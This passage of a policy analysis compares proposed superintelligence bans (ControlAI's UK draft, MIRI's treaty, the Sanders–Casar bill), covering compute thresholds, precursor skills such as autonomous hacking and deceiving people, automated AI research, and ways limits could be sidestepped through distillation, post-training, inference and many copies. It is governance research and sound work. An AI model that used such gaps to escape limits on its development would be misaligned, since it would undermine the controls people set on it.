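The definition hardly changed between the May draft and the bill's introduction. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the September wording with "capability" instead of "capabilities", which makes no practical difference. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the same words and describes the same plan to monitor and restrict precursors. The May draft explains in detail how the plan would work.

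### Resources, skills and accelerants

To make the definition enforceable, the draft relies on three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | compute, with no amount | makes designated suppliers record their customers and report to the Home Secretary |
| Skill | hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology such as weapons | makes developers take precautions against "material" improvements |
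| Accelerant | automated AI research | makes intentional work on it a crime, with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence |

The draft monitors compute but does not cap it, so a developer could legally exceed MIRI's training limit, for example to train the weather-forecasting model described earlier. The draft measures the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI, rather than the compute used in training. Suppliers have to record how much capacity each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for.

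The four skills count only if a system can use them independently. The draft's test for independence disregards people whose involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" and people who merely carry out the system's instructions. A company could not make an autonomous hacking system legal by having an employee click "approve" at every step.

The rule on automated research has no such protection. It covers AI that sets or strongly influences the aims or methods of AI research, unless a person has specified or approved them before each major stage. The research ranges from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. Since the draft does not state that the approval must be meaningful, a manager might keep the work legal by signing plans without reading them. That is a serious gap because the clause is meant to stop AI from building more advanced AI without human direction.

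### How a better score becomes evidence of recklessness

Under the draft, people can go to prison for life if they intentionally work towards superintelligence or show "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing it. Intentional work includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills. A company that trained a model to be much better at autonomous hacking could therefore commit the main offence, even if it only wanted to sell a security product. The draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

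If the improvement was accidental, prosecutors could still argue that the developer was reckless. They would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or of making its development easier. They would also have to prove that the developer failed to consider that risk properly, or continued despite it, when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. A material improvement in a skill creates a presumption only that the substantial risk existed.

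Suppose a company trains a coding assistant, and the share of test networks it can break into unaided rises from 20% to 35%. If that improvement is material, the court presumes that the training created a substantial risk. Prosecutors don't have to explain how better hacking leads to superintelligence, which experts could dispute for months. They still have to prove that the company behaved unreasonably.

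A separate rule can supply that proof. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, which must include filtering training data and ensuring that training does not reward the four skills. If the company had ignored a relevant precaution at the time, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. So a company that followed every precaution would be at much less legal risk than one that didn't, even if their models improved equally.

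This test is stricter than the usual American idea of recklessness, which requires a person to know of the risk. Under the draft, a British developer could be guilty for failing to think about superintelligence. That gives companies a reason to investigate the risk, whereas they can benefit from not investigating under a test based on knowledge.

The draft calls an improvement material if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would see it as a "meaningful increase" in the skill, given the evidence available at the time. No institute or official makes a binding decision. The Home Secretary may prescribe test methods and thresholds, but the results are not conclusive. At a trial, each side would probably call its own experts, and the jury would have to choose between them, with little help from a definition that replaces "material" with "meaningful".

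The draft also applies this definition only to its section on precautions, while the main offence and the presumption are in other sections. A court would probably use the same meaning throughout, but because the bill carries a life sentence, it should explicitly apply the definition to those sections too.

It is also unclear whether a defendant could overturn the presumption of risk. The rule on ignored precautions allows contrary evidence, but the presumption of risk doesn't mention it. British courts would probably allow such evidence, because where possible they have to interpret laws compatibly with human rights, including the presumption of innocence. The House of Lords took this approach to a drug law in 2001. Drafters of national laws under a treaty could avoid the dispute by stating in the text that defendants may rebut the presumption.

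### The government's response

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government refused to support it. The government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was open to narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

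In September, the government rejected another kill-switch amendment, this one from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. A spokesperson argued that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). This is also a good argument against relying on a national ban, and ControlAI's draft exempts work done wholly abroad. But the draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide agreement, which is the obvious answer.

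Neither response criticised the way the bill combines a definition with precursors, but the government had doubts about definitions. In a January 2026 House of Lords answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), it said the definition of superintelligence was a subject of ongoing debate. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

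Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further.

### MIRI's presumption of intent

MIRI's annotated draft treaty relies more than the UK bill does on measurement to determine whether someone has broken the ban. It defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, this definition would be as hard to apply as ControlAI's. The draft therefore requires members to assume that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

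Suppose inspectors discover that a member state has trained a model with three times as much compute as MIRI allows, and the government says the model is for drug discovery. The presumption means that other members don't have to prove this false, perhaps with stolen documents. They need to establish only how much compute the developer used and whether anyone had authorised the run. Even if the model was for drug discovery, the government should have applied for permission first.

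The presumption stops developers from relabelling their work to escape a ban on attempts. It also gives them fair notice, which a presumption based on a vague description would not.

The general prohibition still matters below the limits. If a government tried to build superintelligence with a new method that needed only 10^21 FLOP, it would violate the treaty without triggering the presumption. Its accusers would have to prove what it was trying to build. MIRI's limits on research and on concentrations of chips might expose such a project, but the limit on training compute would not.

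MIRI's two versions of the agreement describe the goal differently. The annotated treaty refers to the power to destroy humanity, while Scher and colleagues, explaining the later version, refer to AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system with a deliberate gap in its abilities, like the earlier example that cannot interpret music, might fit the first description but not the second. The difference doesn't matter above the compute limit, where the presumption applies either way, but below it the wording could decide the case. The two versions also differ on who grants authorisations: a new international agency in the annotated treaty, and the technical body of a coalition led by the United States and China in the later version.

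MIRI's presumption is easier to justify against a state than against a person. Other treaty members can impose sanctions for an unauthorised training run without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. A criminal court should be much more reluctant to imprison an engineer on the basis of a false assumption about her motives. National laws that implement the treaty could avoid this by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the limit, whatever the purpose.

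### Whether the parts correct one another

A ban that combines several rules can catch systems that a single rule would miss. If the small distilled model described earlier had learned to hack without human help, ControlAI's rules on skills could apply to it even though its own training stayed below MIRI's cap. A future system that used little compute and had none of the four listed skills could still violate a general ban on superintelligence.

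A stated goal can also prevent officials from tightening measurable limits without good reason. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to give Parliament evidence or reasoning, before prescribing precautions, that the precautions restrict no more than the threat requires. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months. Without a stated goal, Parliament would find it hard to judge whether a precaution was excessive.

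But combining lines also combines their errors. Suppose a compute limit and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous projects and wrongly forbid 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If breaking either rule is illegal, the ban misses 4% of dangerous projects (0.2 × 0.2) but forbids 19% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If a project is illegal only when it breaks both rules, the ban forbids 1% of harmless projects but misses 36% of dangerous ones. In practice the errors would often be related, because a group that hid its chips from inspectors would also keep its model away from testers. A ban on breaking either rule would then miss more than 4% of dangerous projects.

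The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this problem by using its two parts for different purposes. The schedules mostly determine what governments have to report, and the general purpose criterion determines what is a weapon. If a Schedule 3 entry covers a harmless factory, the main burden is paperwork and perhaps an inspection. In the two AI proposals, the measurable part helps determine who has broken the ban, so a mistake is much more serious.

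ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence vaguely. Its precursors are meant to be measurable, but the draft doesn't yet set an amount of compute or pass marks for the skills, and it defines "material" as "meaningful". The draft could also affect a great deal of ordinary AI, because models that get better at programming tend to get better at hacking, and the draft requires developers to manage skills that transfer in this way. Miotti promises that a ban would leave other AI development free to continue, but under this draft that would depend heavily on how experts interpreted "material".

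MIRI's agreement is much less vague, but its presumption covers a lot of harmless work. A developer who trained a large weather-forecasting model without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence. This is tolerable only if the authority grants permission quickly and fairly, and if rival governments trust it to do so. How well MIRI's limits work also depends on how accurately it has guessed where the danger begins, and adding a definition doesn't make that guess more accurate.

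For a treaty, MIRI's approach is the better starting point, because governments would know in advance what to avoid and would have less to argue about afterwards. Drafters could then use ControlAI's list of skills as the Convention uses its schedules. If a model improved materially in a listed skill, the developer would have to pause and report it, and outside experts would examine the model before anyone faced prosecution. ControlAI's draft already allows the Home Secretary to order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time when a skill approaches a level that threatens national security, even if the developer has done nothing illegal.

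## What each definition would forbid among the systems of 2026

Applying the proposed definitions to real systems helps show whether two honest people would reach the same answer. Five cases cover most of the difficulties. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's closed flagship model. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, trained to reason step by step, that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. The last case is Anthropic, a laboratory where AI now leads a growing share of the research. R1, the small model and ESM3 date from 2024 and 2025, but their developers published enough for outsiders to work out the training compute.

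The table shows whether each definition would forbid building the system or continuing the research once the ban was in force. The cyber clause turns OpenAI's Critical level into a prohibition. The Sanders–Casar column covers the bill's definition of superintelligence and its rule on precursors. It leaves out the bill's temporary pause, which uses the 10^25 figure that already has a column. The UK column applies ControlAI's May 2026 draft and assumes the work takes place in Britain.

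| Case | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Cyber clause | Sanders–Casar bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | yes, almost certain | yes, very likely | unknown | yes, on OpenAI's own finding | definition: arguable; precursors: likely | training it: likely; running it: unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes, certain | no, if only active parameters count | no, certain | probably not | definition: probably not; precursors: unclear | training it: unclear |
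| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | no, unless R1's compute counts too | no | no, certain | very probably not | definition: no; precursors: unclear | training it: unclear |
| ESM3 | yes, by 7% | no, certain | no, certain | no, certain | definition: no; precursors: unclear | no, almost certain |
| Anthropic's AI-led research | only large training runs | only large training runs | only large training runs | only if a model qualifies | definition: no; precursors: likely | unclear |

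### Working out the compute

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any given token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI puts R1, which had further training, at about 4 × 10^24. R1 is clearly illegal under a limit of 10^24 and clearly legal under one of 10^25, if training compute is calculated from active parameters. A calculation using all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10^25 for V3 alone, which would make R1 illegal under both limits.

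Outsiders can also estimate compute from chip time. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while MIRI estimates about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are well above 10^24 and well below 10^25, so the difference doesn't change which definitions would forbid the model.

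EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, which is 7% over the lower limit of 10^24. An outside estimate would rarely be accurate enough to detect so small an excess, so the case would depend on the company's own records. If the company had stopped training slightly earlier, the model would have been legal and almost as good. MIRI's agreement allows exemptions for safe purposes, so the limit might forbid ESM3 only until officials approved it.

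The small DeepSeek model falls just below the limit. DeepSeek started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so that training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP and one pass of training on them took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

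Someone could repeat the whole distillation after the ban with two downloaded models and about 10^21 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about two days. Inspectors would have to approve a run only if it used at least ten times that much compute. The agreement's list of approved methods applies only to runs that need approval, so it would not cover this one.

Astra is the hardest model to place. OpenAI stopped publishing parameter and token counts for its flagship models with GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders can't use the formula and have to estimate how many chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently. If OpenAI trained a model on 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, for two to four months at 25% to 50% efficiency, the total would be between about 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

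On those assumptions the model is far above 10^25, but it could be on either side of 10^27. OpenAI would know which, but a rival government wouldn't, so the highest proposed limit is currently the most likely to cause disputes over closed frontier models. Violations of that limit are, however, easier to detect in other ways. Astra could have used less compute than these figures, since better methods can also improve a model, but outside estimates already put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25.

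### Which models hack too well

A cyber clause would forbid Astra, because OpenAI classified the model as Critical. It would certainly allow ESM3, which produces descriptions of proteins and cannot break into computer systems. It would probably also allow R1, though this is inferred from the timing of OpenAI's classifications. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek released R1. The small model is even less likely than R1 to have reached Critical.

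The UK draft gives a different order. It defines the cyber skill as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently, and sets no minimum difficulty. Having the skill is not an offence, but improving it can be. ControlAI's draft refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity", which suggests comparing a system with its own earlier version, not with the best hacking system available. Improving a small model from very poor to mediocre at hacking might therefore be an offence, even though Astra was far better at it.

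Under the same rule, training Astra would probably have been risky for OpenAI in Britain. Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI designed any of the training to achieve that, it would have committed the draft's main offence. If the improvement was a by-product of better programming, the draft's presumption of risk would still apply.

It is less clear whether Astra itself is a superintelligence under the draft. Astra can take control of a hardened operating system, and someone might argue that it could therefore "circumvent" the police or the intelligence services and seriously damage national security. OpenAI's tests of individual programs don't establish that, and the draft doesn't specify how many of the authorities a system must be able to defeat.

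### Whether Astra already matches people

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Casar announced their bill and published a summary with the "match or exceed" wording. The same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, OpenAI had arguably released a system that the summary's wording would forbid.

Good evidence supports his view. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level problems, and that Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, declared the tier saturated. Few mathematicians could do as well across so many specialised fields.

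The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, are harder to interpret because they depend on the software used with the model. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software, well short of people, and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI, almost equal to them. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, disputed that it is (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026).

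A court applying "match or exceed" could agree with either side without misreading these results, because it would have to choose which people to compare Astra with and what counts as a broad range. If it chose the average adult, the wording would easily cover Astra. It might even cover DeepSeek-R1, which is much better than the average adult at mathematics and programming. If the court chose leading specialists and looked at performance on long projects that need judgment and memory, Astra would probably be legal. I don't think more benchmark scores would settle this, because the disagreement is mostly about which comparison the law requires.

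The introduced bill's wording weakens the case against Astra. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the definition as covering a system that beats human performance "in most domains or tasks". Equalling people is no longer enough, so a company could claim to have built AGI without admitting that it had built a superintelligence. But prosecutors could still base an argument on "or tasks", because Astra may beat most people at most short tasks that fit on a screen, such as solving an equation or correcting a program, while falling short in whole domains such as running a hospital.

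Current systems look easier to rule out under the bill's other test for superintelligence, which is based on power. Stan reports that a system must be able to "plan and carry out" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Designing a weapon for someone else to use probably wouldn't meet that wording, and breaking into one hardened computer falls far short of disempowering humanity.

Astra is more likely to break the rule on precursors, which in Roll Call's account include deceiving humans and helping to design certain weapons. On a literal reading, R1 and its small imitator could also break that rule, since both can write a convincing lie. ESM3 might break the part on biological weapons if its protein designs could help someone make a toxin. But Stan describes self-modification, another precursor, as a warning sign for the new department to monitor. The answers in the table are uncertain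 mainly because such a trait might lead to closer monitoring instead of a prohibition.

### A laboratory that automates its own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure covers only Anthropic's projects, classified by its own categories.

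FLOP limits would stop Anthropic from training large models but would barely affect this work, because Claude could still design and run thousands of small experiments, each below any proposed limit. MIRI's agreement addresses such experiments through separate restrictions on research, which MIRI warns would be harder to verify if AI research ability became widespread.

The UK draft addresses automated research directly. Its test of "material autonomy" covers AI that shapes the aims or methods of research without a person's approval before each stage. Claude probably shapes them in the work it leads, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether people approve each stage beforehand, because someone can supervise a project without doing that.

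Suppose a researcher approves a project to make training 10% cheaper. Claude chooses the methods, runs 40 experiments and changes its approach after each one, and the researcher reviews the results every evening. The draft doesn't define a stage, so the project could count as one stage or dozens. If it is one, the approval at the start may keep the project legal. If each change of approach begins a new stage, Claude has gone through dozens without approval, and the people responsible could face life imprisonment.

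It also applies only where AI would do the research "to a substantial extent". Lawyers could dispute whether 26% is substantial and what total the percentage refers to. Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure is less relevant, because a model that writes code to a person's instructions is not setting the aims or methods.

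The draft is in one respect broader than a test of how much research AI currently does, because it forbids pursuing the *objective* of enabling autonomous AI research. A laboratory could therefore break the law well before it succeeded. MIRI cites OpenAI's plan to develop a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". A prosecutor in Britain might find that announcement better evidence than Anthropic's percentage, unless OpenAI could show that people would approve every stage.

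The American sponsors have the same concern. Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the release in the Orlando Advocate. Claude's supervised work has human input, so it might not count as the recursive self-improvement that Casar said the bill targets. But "instead of humans" seems to fit any project that Claude leads in place of a researcher.

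### What happens to models that already exist

A ban that covers widely used models has to specify whether people may keep running them. MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but not to retrain either from scratch, for example to remove private information from the training data. A run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, according to MIRI, so the rule would affect many companies that are far from the frontier.

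Routine updates would become harder as models got larger. The agreement's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is 1% of the training compute of a 10^25 FLOP model. That is enough for typical fine-tuning, so developers could maintain most models up to that size as they do now. For a 10^27 FLOP model, the limit would be 0.01% of training compute. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 would probably be illegal, because rough estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

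The American pause would prohibit further training of larger models but allow their continued use. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the pause's threshold. Under the terms The Standard reports, anyone who had downloaded it could apparently keep using it but not fine-tune it. They could modify R1 freely, although R1 is better at mathematics and programming.

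The pause would also stop companies from deploying unreleased systems, so it would need to define "unreleased". If the pause had begun after OpenAI's first testers received Astra's full cyber abilities but before other defenders did, OpenAI could have argued that the model was already public, and officials could have replied that the version with full abilities was not.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, according to Stan. Tom's Guide points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the permanent ban covers distributing and acquiring superintelligence as well as developing it, so the dispute over Astra would matter even if OpenAI never trained another model. If Astra were found to meet the definition, it could be destroyed.

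The UK draft has no exemption for existing models. It would take effect three months after becoming law, after which anyone who intentionally operated a superintelligence would commit an offence, regardless of when the developer built it. Each further day would count as another offence, and a company could face an additional daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The government would have six months from the date the draft became law to set up the scheme that protects people who report accidental breaches. A company unsure about its model could therefore be at risk of prosecution for up to three months before it had a protected way to ask for leniency.

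The draft punishes training that merely makes a model better at hacking, but it doesn't forbid anyone to operate the resulting model unless it is a superintelligence. After a conviction for the main offence, courts would have to order the destruction of models and data, but only those used in or produced by the development or operation "of an ASI system". On a plain reading, a developer could therefore go to prison for improving a model's hacking skills without the model being destroyed. The Home Secretary could still use the draft's emergency power to take the model out of service, but would have to make a statement to Parliament before each renewal.

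## Whether a fixed amount of computation keeps marking the same danger

A compute limit sorts most 2026 systems fairly cleanly, but only as long as developers keep training models the same way. If they learn to reach the same abilities with less computation, a limit of 10^24 FLOP will start to permit models that its drafters meant to stop. Supporters and critics of compute limits disagree mainly about how fast this will happen and whether governments can do anything about it.

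Training compute can become a less reliable measure of a model's capability. As developers improve their algorithms and data, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Developers also add abilities after pre-training with little extra compute, often by copying them from a stronger model. Anyone who runs a model can improve its results by using more computation on each answer or by having many copies work together.

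### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year. It will fall tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP, in 1 ÷ log10(r) years, which is about 2.1 years if r = 3.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^23 | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
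| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The last column matters most for enforcement, because 16 H100s, which MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 operations in under three weeks.

Researchers have published estimates at all four rates. The lowest comes from a study that covered only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, also from a 2024 study.

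The estimate of 6 comes from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability (C) depends on its training compute (F) as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, since models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

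The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply progress of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the higher figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold.

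The individual lines show training efficiency improving by anywhere from 2 to 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Epoch paper, argued that the result was largely due to two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and got an average of 44 times a year and the same median. Shah withdrew that objection but still preferred the median, and warned that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. The two agreed that an estimate of 3 times a year is too low.

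Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers match an ability that someone else already reached. These developers can train on the earlier model's output, and they benefit from knowing that the ability is possible. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, to isolate what a developer's own training compute achieves. When they tried a method like Scher's, their estimate was about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, and they considered it unreliable.

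The overall judgments are closer together than the headline figures. Scher's best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates, gives a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It adds that this number is a rough judgment that might change from day to day.

Which rate a ban should use depends on the danger it targets. The catch-up rate applies to GPT-6 Astra's hacking because other developers could try to match it. Nobody has built a superintelligence to copy, and Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed to reach existing abilities but doesn't help developers reach higher ones. The compute needed for the first superintelligence will therefore probably fall more slowly than catch-up estimates suggest, though nobody can measure that rate before such a system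 exists.

Catch-up could still undermine MIRI's limit, which MIRI set while citing a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given model. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could in two years match a model that takes 9 × 10^24 today. At Scher's twentyfold rate, it could match one that takes 4 × 10^26, which is within the range estimated earlier for Astra. Scher's rate may not hold for models that large, since the data come mostly from weaker ones. If it does, the limit would allow models as capable as those at the 2026 frontier, although it was intended to keep AI below the 2025 frontier.

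### Why cheap copies improve faster than the frontier

Compute matters more for reaching a new level of capability than for matching an old one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. For the best models, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A cap on training compute would have removed the larger of these two sources of progress.

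Modest abilities, by contrast, have come to need far less compute. A score of 15% on the exam, after adjusting for lucky guesses, first took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Later, one of the major developers reached it with about 2.5 × 10^21, a fiftyfold reduction. MIRI's agreement would have required approval for the earlier run but not the later one. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

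Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company. After they allowed for release date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Some of that difference may reflect specialisation, since a model tuned for exams will seem more efficient when exams are the measure. Still, a compute limit treats two training runs with the same FLOP total as equal, even though they can produce very different models.

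### Adding abilities after pre-training

Post-training can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Epoch AI's review cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained roughly a factor of ten on difficult science and mathematics tests.

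MIRI's limit includes the compute used in post-training, but it can't account for how much post-training improves a model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 10^22 on post-training that improves it as much as ten times the pre-training compute would. The total is exactly 10^24 FLOP, so the model is legal under the limit, but on the tests in question it performs like an older model trained with almost 10^25. Post-training at the frontier can take much more than 1% of the total compute, and developers publish too little about it for anyone to work out a trend.

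Distillation saves even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train the original. As with the small distilled model described earlier, the saving depends on whether the rule also counts the original model's training. If it does, DistilBERT's total is 103% of BERT's.

### Running a model for longer, or running many copies

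A limit on training compute does not restrict how people use a legal model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, that the thresholds in the European AI Act and the former American executive order do not cover this. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

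The extra computation is small compared with training. The earlier model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses 1.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/70,000 of MIRI's training limit. Making many attempts works best when a computer can check the answers. Software can immediately identify which of 1,000 attempted break-ins succeeded, but it can't easily pick the best of 1,000 plans for a military campaign.

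Better supporting software can also raise a model's performance without further training, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Many copies can also work at once. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could train a model of this size up to the 10^24 limit in about a month. If the chips then run at 10% of their maximum speed and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the same cluster can run about 14,000 copies. On the same assumptions, Aguirre's separate limit of 10^20 operations a second would allow one system to contain more than a million copies.

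How dangerous this is depends on whether quantity can replace quality. In the GovAI paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that in AI research it often cannot. Standard economic models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. On this view, a million copies of a legal model would still get stuck on any task that no single copy could do. But if one copy could do all the tasks, the number of copies would determine how fast the work went.

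Defenders of training limits can partly answer this objection by arguing that if dangerous results require enormous amounts of computation during use, people could get them only on large clusters, which a ban would monitor anyway. Barnett (2026) makes this point for MIRI in *The Closing Window*. But this computation may cost little. Scher cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently manage, which are the tasks most relevant to a ban.

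Governments can respond to better training methods by lowering the limit on training compute. But a lower limit doesn't stop people from running a model they already have for longer, so inference is the more serious gap for existing models.

### A filter or a prohibition

Several critics accept compute thresholds for choosing which models to examine but doubt they can do more. Sara Hooker's 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds made this objection early. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a shift in compute from training to inference would weaken rules tied to training. A report for California by Bommasani and colleagues favoured combining compute with other measures. Ansari calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that is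 necessary but not sufficient.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, prominent defenders of compute thresholds, recommended using training compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. A filter can tolerate many mistakes because an evaluator can clear any harmless model it selects. A prohibition has no such review unless its drafters add one.

The threshold for a filter and the threshold for a prohibition also need to move in opposite directions. As developers spend more on training, more models cross a fixed threshold, and a regulator with limited staff may want to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that one group of specialists recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. A ban's threshold has to fall, because the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous model falls every year. Experience with adjusting the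 European threshold will therefore be a poor guide to adjusting a ban.

However, the critics' evidence weakens the case for a compute-based ban less than it might seem. Such a ban requires an amount of compute below which nobody can build anything dangerous, even with great skill, but it doesn't require compute to predict how capable each model will be. A mediocre model trained with 10^26 FLOP is evidence against using compute to predict capability, but it doesn't show that someone could build a dangerous model below the limit.

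In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate something close to a ceiling on the scores developers could reach with each pre-training budget after up-to-date post-training. They fitted this boundary on earlier models and checked it against later ones. It held on four of six tests, with an error below 2%, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning.

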